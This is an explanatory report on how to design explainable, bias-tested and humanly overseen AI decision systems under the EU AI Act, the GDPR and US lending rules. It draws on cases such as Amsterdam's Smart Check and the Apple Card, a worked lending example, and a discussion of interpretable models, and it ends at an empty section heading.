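# Building explainability, bias mitigation and human oversight into regulated AI systems

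## What explainability, bias mitigation and human oversight mean in a regulated AI system

Explainability, bias mitigation and human oversight are aims that lawmakers have set for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help make decisions about people. Anyone such a system turns down should be able to learn why. The system should not put people at an unfair disadvantage because of their sex, ethnicity or disability, and a person with the power to overrule it should monitor it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the European Union law of that name, gives a practical reason for such rules: people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a particular result, which makes it hard to judge whether it has treated a job applicant or a benefit claimant unfairly.

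### Regulated systems and the people around them

The Act covers machine-based systems that work out from their inputs what output to produce, such as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Most of these systems carry few duties. The duties depend on how a system is used, so a method for ranking job applicants is regulated much more heavily than the same method used to rank songs. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of uses that carry the strictest duties short of a ban. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under safety law, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal enforcement of oversight.

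The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, has cases from three fields:

- In lending, a system turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number that supports a decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage.
- In welfare, a system works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and recommends an answer to a case handler.
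- In medicine, a system in an emergency department puts patients in order of priority.

The European Commission's *Employment* describes a system that scores job applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants to decide who gets an interview. A tool that only books interview slots is not subject to the strict duties, because it does not evaluate anyone.

Four parties matter in each case. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the organisation that develops or commissions the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer as the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch the outputs, with the power to disregard, change or stop them. The affected person is the person the system helps to make a decision about. In lending, these might be a software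 company, a bank, a loan officer and a loan applicant.

A single organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a city builds a welfare model for its own staff. Responsibility can also be disputed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated the task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, so it let the applicants pursue the company as the employers' agent. A further decision in June 2026 was not a final ruling on the merits, as the law firm Duane Morris pointed out.

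### From inputs to a decision

Many of these systems work in two steps. A model turns what the organisation knows about a person into a number called the score. A rule then turns the score into a decision, usually by comparing it with a cut-off called the threshold.

The first step can be as simple as adding up points. The German credit bureau SCHUFA builds its new consumer score from twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. A consumer with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that alone, as PwC Legal explains, and the total places the consumer in a band that corresponds to lenders' own risk categories. For other models, the developer supplies records of people whose outcomes are known, and a training procedure adjusts how much each input counts until the scores fit those outcomes as well as possible. The resulting calculation may be short enough for a person to read, or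 it may involve millions of operations that nobody can follow.

Amsterdam's "Smart Check" worked in this second way. The city built it to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and trained it on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, traced its development with the city's cooperation. The model took 15 inputs about an applicant and produced a score, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. (A high score was bad news here; in lending it is usually good news.)

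The threshold is chosen separately from the model, and a bad choice can lead to poor decisions even when the model's scores are reasonable. When Amsterdam tried the system on live applications in 2023, it flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suspected that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff had been flagging only about 7 percent of the real population. A higher threshold would have spared many people an investigation but missed some applications that needed one, and every threshold involves this trade-off.

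### The three aims

Explainability means that people can get an account of how the system reached its output, in a form they can understand and use. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for German companies, distinguishes two broad approaches. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the full calculation. The other is post-hoc explanation, where a separate method produces the account afterwards because nobody can read the model itself.

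In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be more useful to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

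Bias mitigation means finding and reducing unfair differences in how a system treats groups of people. These differences often start in the data. Smart Check was trained on past investigations, so if caseworkers had been too quick to suspect applicants without Dutch nationality, its scores would tend to reproduce that mistake. Removing nationality from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs can correlate with it. None of Smart Check's 15 inputs stated a characteristic that discrimination law protects, but its designers knew that some might act as proxies.

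Human oversight means that a person can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and, if necessary, stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act adds that overseers must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out, the article requires someone who is able to override the system, so a person's presence alone does not meet the duty.

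### How each aim can fail on its own

Explainability, bias mitigation and human oversight sometimes support one another, but a system can meet two of these aims and still fail the third.

Explanation was the weak point of the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs launched with Apple in the United States in 2019. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and that customer service could not tell him why. The New York State Department of Financial Services, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found no unlawful discrimination. Men and women with comparable credit records got similar results. The bank could name the factors behind every decision that the regulator asked about, but it had not given those reasons to the customers. The law required it to do so only when it refused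 credit altogether. Human oversight was also imperfect. Staff could overrule the model, and within days of the public complaints they raised two women's limits to match their husbands', but ordinary customers at first had to wait six months before they could appeal.

In Amsterdam, the failure was bias. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model developers choose because it lets people see what each input contributes to the score. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged case merited investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and work instructions to guard against automation bias.

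The city had tested for bias before the live pilot. The system's first version was almost twice as likely to flag applicants wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality, and the city adjusted the training data until that gap had nearly gone. New gaps appeared in the pilot, some of them in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. The city shelved the system in November 2023. These figures come from analyses that the city ran for Lighthouse Reports and could not reproduce exactly, although the differences did not change the substance. Three conscientious employees would not have caught the problem, because each looked at one file at a time and a pattern across groups appears only when someone counts the files together.

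Human oversight can also be the missing part. One of the European Commission's examples is a ride-hailing platform that sets drivers' pay from demand, passenger ratings and completion times. The platform formally has human oversight, but the algorithm alone sets the pay and appeals rarely change anything. Even if such a platform published its full formula and the formula treated every group of drivers equally, a driver whose pay dropped because of a clerical error in their rating would know the cause but find nobody able to correct it.

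### Engineering patterns

Success with one aim is poor evidence of success with another, so engineers need designs for each. Many of these designs are engineering patterns, which are reusable designs for recurring problems, with known drawbacks and known ways of failing. Software engineers adopted the idea from the architect Christopher Alexander. *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (2023) lists four essential parts of a pattern: a name, a problem, a solution and the consequences of using it.

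Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, applied the format to AI ethics, drawing on 205 academic publications and 69 sources from industry and government. They argued that lists of ethical principles gave developers little to act on, and that technical research focused too narrowly on the algorithm and on the few principles that can be expressed mathematically, such as fairness and privacy. Problems can arise anywhere in a system, including its data and the parts that contain no AI. Their entries therefore record the context in which a solution applies, its benefits, its drawbacks and its known uses.

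Amsterdam corrected its training data by reweighting, a technique that counters bias from past decisions by making some past cases count for more in training and others for less. Among applications that had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. Full-time parents, who already received more wrong flags than other applicants, fared worse after the change. The pilot also showed that a correction can appear to work on old data but fail on new applications, which is a reason to count wrong flags by group once the system is live.

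### The lending example

Real cases seldom come with complete figures. A lender, for instance, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The figures for an invented lender can include those outcomes.

In this invented example, a lender has 10,000 applicants in two groups, A and B, which differ in a protected attribute such as ethnicity. A model scores every applicant, and the lender approves those who score above a threshold. A decision is right if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

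| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 6,400 | 1,400 | 7,800 |
| – of whom the model approves | 5,760 | 1,120 | 6,880 |
| – of whom the model refuses | 640 | 280 | 920 |
| Applicants who would default | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |
| – of whom the model approves | 480 | 150 | 630 |
| – of whom the model refuses | 1,120 | 450 | 1,570 |
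| All approvals | 6,240 | 1,270 | 7,510 |
| Right decisions | 6,880 | 1,570 | 8,450 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,120 | 430 | 1,550 |

(Some numbers recur in the table by coincidence.)

The model is right in 8,450 of 10,000 cases, or 84.5 percent, but a lender that approved everybody would already be right in 7,800. Of the model's 1,550 errors, 920 deny a deserved loan to someone who would have repaid it. The other 630 approve someone who defaults, which costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with debts they cannot repay.

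All three aims apply to these figures. The lender refuses 2,490 people, any of whom may want to know why. Among applicants who would repay, it refuses one in five in group B and one in ten in group A, a difference that may indicate bias but doesn't prove it. A loan officer reviewing the decisions has to find the 1,550 wrong ones without the table.

### The order of the work

A team building a regulated AI system first turns each legal duty into a testable requirement. It then chooses between an interpretable model and one that will need post-hoc explanations, since much of the later work depends on that choice. Next, the team produces the explanations and checks their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model computed. A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader, so the team also tests the explanations with the people who will receive them.

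The team first measures bias, then reduces it and measures the trade-offs. It designs human oversight next, because what overseers need depends partly on the errors that remain, and then tests whether overseers catch those errors. Logging, monitoring and auditing begin once the system is in use. At this stage, Amsterdam discovered that its bias correction had not held up with real applicants.

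## Turning the legal duties into requirements that can be tested

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't define "effectively", and it sets no numerical threshold that engineers could use to judge whether a design has succeeded. Other duties in the Act are just as open-ended, such as the requirements that training data be "sufficiently representative" and that an explanation be "clear and meaningful".

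An engineer has to turn each duty into a testable requirement that names who must act, what is measured and what result counts as a pass. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The articles on bias, transparency and oversight set no values for these thresholds, so providers have to choose their own and be able to defend them.

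### Splitting the text into single requirements

One paragraph of law often contains several duties. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for separating them and applied it to Articles 8 to 15, the core requirements for high-risk systems. They started with the smallest numbered unit of text, such as a single lettered point, and looked for the verbs "shall", "must" and "may", because each usually introduces a separate statement. Article 9(6), for instance, contains two requirements. One sentence requires providers to test the system, and the next requires the tests to ensure that the system performs consistently.

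The procedure produced 111 candidate requirements. The researchers removed four from Article 8, which only points to the articles after it, and seven that gave permission instead of imposing a duty. They also removed six about bodies such as the European Commission and seven that only introduced a list. That left 87.

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the 87 requirements by what they demand. Of these, 27 address a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or automation bias, 40 require a process and 20 require a document. More than two-thirds of the requirements concern how a provider organises and records its work, and a company could meet many of those with a system that still treats people badly. Most of the AI-specific requirements are in Articles 10 and 14, where they make up 11 of 19 and 8 of 12 requirements respectively. Only 2 of the 16 requirements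 in Article 13 are specific to AI, and the rest are about documents.

These counts depend on judgement. The raters' agreement scored 0.69 overall but only 0.61 on which requirements address an AI-specific risk, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All four raters worked at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the resulting list of risks as a minimum, since Article 9 requires providers to look for every known and foreseeable risk.

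Their list also shows how quickly such work can go out of date. It traces three privacy risks to Article 10(5), which the July 2026 amendment replaced with a new Article 4a. Each requirement should therefore cite the version of the law it came from.

### Choosing a measure and a pass mark

Some duties can be tested directly. For example, Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and an engineer can check this by trying to retrieve a log from six months ago.

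Other duties concern things that nobody can observe directly, such as the Article 14 requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Training certificates are easy to count, but an overseer who has one may still approve everything the system recommends. The catch rate, meaning the share of the system's errors that overseers correct when shown them, is closer to the purpose of the duty. It takes more work to measure, because someone has to prepare cases with known right answers.

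A pass mark has to allow for chance. In the lending example, suppose the lender sends reasons to all 2,490 people it refuses and wants to be confident that fewer than 2 percent of these letters are faulty. Checking 20 letters would not be enough, because if exactly 2 percent were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain no faulty letters about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). With a random sample of 149, that probability falls just below 5 percent (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049), so the lender could set the pass mark at no faults in 149 randomly chosen letters.

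The team should choose the measure, the sample and the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick a measure the system passes.

### Who owes what to whom under the AI Act

**Article 10** requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 4a lets the provider process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. Article 10 gives affected persons no claim against the provider, but anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

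**Article 13** covers transparency only between the provider and the deployer. The provider must make the system's output clear enough for the deployer to interpret and must supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. Article 13 does not require anyone to explain a decision to the person it affects.

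Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a way to stop it, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

**Article 26** requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer needs at least one check for each of these four requirements. For example, a training record is evidence of training, and evidence of authority could be that a loan officer can override a refusal without a manager's approval. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty.

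The duties of provider and deployer depend on each other. However well a bank trains its staff, they can't override a score if the software has no way to do it. They also need enough time to read each file, which the software company can't give them.

An affected person can use **Article 86** directly. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call it the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected persons. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's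 main elements. Annex III includes credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.

The deployer owes this explanation even if another company built the model. A bank that buys a scoring system should therefore make the purchase conditional on the seller providing the information the bank needs to explain its decisions.

### When the duties begin

The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the organisations involved. They include Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26, and will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Union said it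 postponed them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time.

Article 86 was not postponed, because it is in Chapter IX. It applies from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. Stanciu (2025) gave the same date in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, a German conference talk from before the amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that the amendment left the general date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates.

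It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027, for two reasons. The right applies only to "high-risk" systems, but the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Article 6, which is among the postponed provisions. Article 111 also limits how the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the high-risk rules begin. The Act covers their operators, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, Article 111 exempts the deployers of every such system in use today.

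An affected person could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators postponed many other provisions but not this one. Neither the Act nor the amendment settles the question.

If a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline, Article 111 allows it to keep selling copies of the same type and model after 2027 without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that buys a scoring system in 2028 may therefore receive one that never had to meet Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must meet the requirements by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

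Providers also lack final guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 and consulted on them until July, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### What the GDPR already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

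Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word has caused much of the difficulty. A decision still falls under the article if the person reviewing it lacks the training or authority to depart from the system's output. However, Wendehorst and Dorffner report a widespread view that the article stopped applying once someone examined each case, even if automation bias led them to follow the system.

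The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act probably goes further. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it covers any use of a system's output that can substantially influence the result, although the Act's preamble refers more narrowly to decisions based mainly on the output. If a loan officer carefully reviews every score, the applicant may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still have a right under Article 86.

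Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The court ruled on this right in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract (C-203/22). The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

This ruling gives an engineer two things to test. The first is whether the explanation identifies the data that the system actually used and describes how they affected the result. A plausible account that doesn't match the model's calculation would fail this test. The second is whether an ordinary reader can understand the explanation.

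The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A company therefore needs to be able to produce the details of an individual decision even if it never intends to publish them.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the AI Act and the GDPR should not require separate explanations. A lender can write one explanation that covers the system's role, the main elements of the decision, and the personal data involved. The GDPR right is already in force, so uncertainty about Article 86 is a poor reason to delay writing it.

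### Lending and other decisions in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, so the duties depend on the field and the state.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor to tell applicants about a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The creditor must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. This duty is easier to test than Article 86, because an engineer can check the date of each notice and compare its reasons with the factors that lowered the score most.

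In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau weakened the rules on bias by amending Regulation B to remove liability for disparate impact. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute, known as disparate treatment, remains illegal.

Before the change, the gap between groups A and B in the lending example could have helped support a claim under Regulation B even if the lender had not intended the gap. The gap alone no longer creates liability under that rule, but other laws may still apply. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. A lender that stops measuring the gap would be unprepared for such a claim and less able to notice if its model had started refusing applicants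 based on a proxy for a protected attribute.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, is broader than the credit rules. From January 2027, it provides for explanation, correction and human review of automated decisions, each of which needs its own test.

Bank supervisors are also concerned that a bad model can endanger the bank itself. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that called for "effective challenge" of models by informed people independent enough to criticise them. It described validation as checking the model's design, monitoring the model continually, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. These activities can supply evidence for several of the requirements above, but a model can predict defaults accurately overall and still perform badly for a small group of borrowers.

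### Medical systems

Medical AI can fall under either of the AI Act's two starting dates. A system that is a medical device, or part of one, is generally high-risk under Annex I if the device needs an outside safety assessment, and its starting date is then 2 August 2028. Systems that prioritise patients in emergency care are listed in Annex III, and their starting date is 2 December 2027. A triage system may also be a medical device, in which case its provider would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

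The difference affects patients too, because Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list. A patient whom an AI system gives low priority in an emergency queue may be able to demand an explanation under that article, but one whose scan an AI device misreads would have to rely on other law.

Some duties for medical devices could still change. The July 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit certain AI Act requirements where product safety law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Until then, device makers can't be sure which requirements will come from the AI Act and which from device law.

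In the United States, explainability can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates a product as a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't need to rely primarily on them. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Developers who want to use the exclusion should test whether clinicians can find and assess the basis for a recommendation in the time they have.

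### The European standards

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to have met the legal duties it covers, but only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

EN 18286, on quality management, is now a European standard. The others most relevant here are still drafts, marked by the prefix "pr": prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18283 on bias, and the three parts of prEN 18229, whose topics include logging (Part 1) and human oversight (Part 3). Engineers can already use methods from a draft, but following it gives no legal presumption of conformity, and the final version may differ.

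Critics object that this process lets technical bodies settle questions about people's rights. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, and questioned whether the standards bodies were suited to decisions about fundamental rights.

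Defenders of this approach can reply that legislation is poorly suited to technical detail that keeps changing. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that other EU product safety laws divide the work in the same way. Article 82 of the Act also lets an authority require further measures for an AI system that complies fully but still presents a risk to fundamental rights. If an authority traces a breach to a fault in a standard, and the Commission agrees that the authority's action was justified, the Commission must begin a procedure to challenge the standard.

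This reply is convincing for methods, such as how to calculate a difference between groups or how large a sample to take, but less so for pass marks. Expertise in statistics doesn't answer whether a lender may refuse twice as many creditworthy people in one group as in another, because that is a question about fairness. The authorities' powers also tend to apply only after a system is on the market, when it may already have harmed people.

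### Five requirements for the lending example

Suppose a software company is the provider of the model in the lending example. The company and the lender agree on the pass marks below, none of which comes from the law.

For bias, they compare true positive rates, meaning the model's approval rates among applicants who would repay. The rate is 90 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B, so the model fails a test that allows a difference of at most 5 percentage points. The instructions for use must report accuracy by group, because the overall figure of 84.5 percent does not show that accuracy is 86 percent in group A and 78.5 percent in group B.

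The oversight test needs a minimum for errors caught and a maximum for correct decisions overturned, because a loan officer who reversed every decision would catch all the errors but also overturn every correct decision.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the team measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine and mitigate bias (Article 10) | Provider; the authority enforces it | Difference in true positive rate between groups A and B, on test cases with known outcomes | At most 5 percentage points |
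| Inform the deployer (Article 13) | Provider to lender | Difference between the accuracy stated for each group and the result of a repeat test | At most 2 percentage points for each group |
| Make oversight effective (Article 14) | Provider, through the system's design | Loan officers' decisions on 200 test files, 50 of which contain a wrong output | At least 30 of the 50 errors corrected, and at most 15 of the 150 right outputs overturned |
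| Tell people about the system (Article 26) | Lender to every applicant | Applicants with a notice on record | All 10,000 |
| Explain the decision (Article 86) | Lender to refused applicants who ask; here it writes to all 2,490 | Letters that omit the system's role or give the wrong main reasons, in a random sample of 149 | None |

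## Choosing between a model that can be read and one that must be explained afterwards

The choice of model affects how easily the lender can put the right reasons in its refusal letters. With an interpretable model, staff can take the reasons directly from the calculation that produced the score. With any other model, they need a post-hoc method, such as one that estimates how much each input contributed, and must check that the resulting explanation matches what the model computed. The team should therefore choose the type of model before designing any explanations, because changing it later means building and testing a new model.

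### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

A scorecard adds up points to estimate a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that estimates the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Four lines can each add a point, for instance for two or more prior arrests or for being 18 to 24 at release. The fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent, so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

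A probation officer could have written this scorecard by hand, but an algorithm produced it from data. It searched for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that made the following sum as small as possible:

prediction error on past cases + λ × number of lines

The number λ is the penalty for each extra line, so a line stays in only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh that penalty. Lenders mostly use scorecards based on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), this method had become the industry standard by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending.

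A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits decides the case. One of Rudin's examples predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that requires more than 130 pieces of information. Anyone reading the list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, which a lawyer would want to know before it was used.

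A decision tree arranges yes-or-no questions in branches, each ending in a prediction. It is readable only if it is short. Older algorithms pick one question at a time, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the best tree overall and penalize size, as the scorecard algorithm does. With a penalty of 0.01, the tree gains another branch only if the branch removes at least one percentage point of error on the training data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that one such algorithm produced much smaller trees than the conventional method at almost the same accuracy, though training took longer.

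### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model uses a curve for each input where a scorecard uses points. Its formula is:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

In a lending model, p is the probability that the applicant repays, and g(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is the starting point for every applicant. Each f with one input is a curve that shows how much that input contributes at each value. A few terms take two inputs because the effect of one can depend on the other.

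*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that scorecards and linear models are special cases of this formula. A linear model can represent only straight-line relationships, which is often unrealistic. The risk of reoffending, for instance, falls with age and then levels off.

Suppose the lender in the lending example used a very small additive model with three inputs, and approved applicants whose probability of repaying was at least 60 percent. The calculation for one applicant might look like this:

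| Term | Applicant's data | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---:|
| Constant | – | +1.3 |
| Missed payments | 2 in the past year | −1.1 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45 percent | −0.6 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.3 |
| Debt share and years in job together | 45 percent, 6 years | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.3 |

A total of −0.3 corresponds to a probability of 43 percent (1 / (1 + e^0.3)), so the lender refuses the loan, mainly because of the missed payments and then the debt. The lender can also work out what would have changed the result, the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested giving to customers. If the curve for missed payments is at +0.2 for someone with none, the same applicant with no missed payments would have had a total of 1.0 and a probability of 73 percent, enough for approval.

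The last term before the total is harder to explain because the −0.2 belongs to two inputs jointly, and the model has no rule for dividing it between them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) identifies this as one of two drawbacks of pairwise terms. The other is that no single plot shows an input's whole effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the time of day was spread over one curve and seven surfaces.

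One way to fit the curves is with an explainable boosting machine, the type of model Amsterdam used for Smart Check. It adds up many small decision trees that each use only one input, so the trees for each input form a step-shaped curve. It can then add terms for selected pairs of inputs.

### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint lets the score move in only one direction as an input increases. With such a constraint on missed payments, an applicant who has missed more payments than an otherwise identical applicant would never get the higher score. In an additive model without pairs, the curve for missed payments could fall or stay flat but never rise. If missed payments also appear in a pair, the constraint must hold for the sum of the curve and the pair's surface.

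Developers can impose the same rule on boosted trees, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. As it builds each tree, the software rejects any split that would break the required direction and limits the values at the ends of the branches. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, chose the direction for each input from economic reasoning and earlier research, and checked it using only the training data. Koklev also checked that higher values of each input meant more of what it measured, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed.

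Koklev then compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public datasets of loans, credit cards and company bankruptcies. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The constraints lowered AUC by 0.1 to 0.2 percent on the two largest datasets. The largest drop was 2.4 percent, on Polish company data where 41 of the 64 inputs were constrained. The squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 12.9 percent on the same data, so a lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates should check their accuracy separately.

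A constraint on boosted trees guarantees one property that a lender can state to an applicant and an auditor can test. The model is still not readable, since nobody can follow hundreds of trees.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well, which she says is usually the case. She defines a black box as a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

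Part of Rudin's case is that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched it perfectly would be a full copy, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, one person in ten may get a false account. An explanation can also predict the output correctly for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS using race as an input, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have produced the same pattern from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

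People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. If staff mistype 1 percent of the 130 items that COMPAS uses, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). The COMPAS score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine the two, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it. With a five-line scorecard, they could see at once what was left out.

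The most disputed part of Rudin's case is the claim that a readable model need not be less accurate. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the results of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants for a black box with explanations. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the two approaches performed equally well on that data.

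She also offers a theoretical reason. When outcomes are noisy, many different models fit the data almost equally well, and such a large set probably includes some simple ones. Rudin (2025) develops this argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness, so extra complexity soon stops helping. She adds that people who found a trade-off had often compared complex models with straight-line models or with trees from 1980s algorithms, both weaker than a modern additive model.

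She therefore proposes two policies. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. A team can adopt the milder rule without waiting for a law.

### Images, text and overgrown additive models

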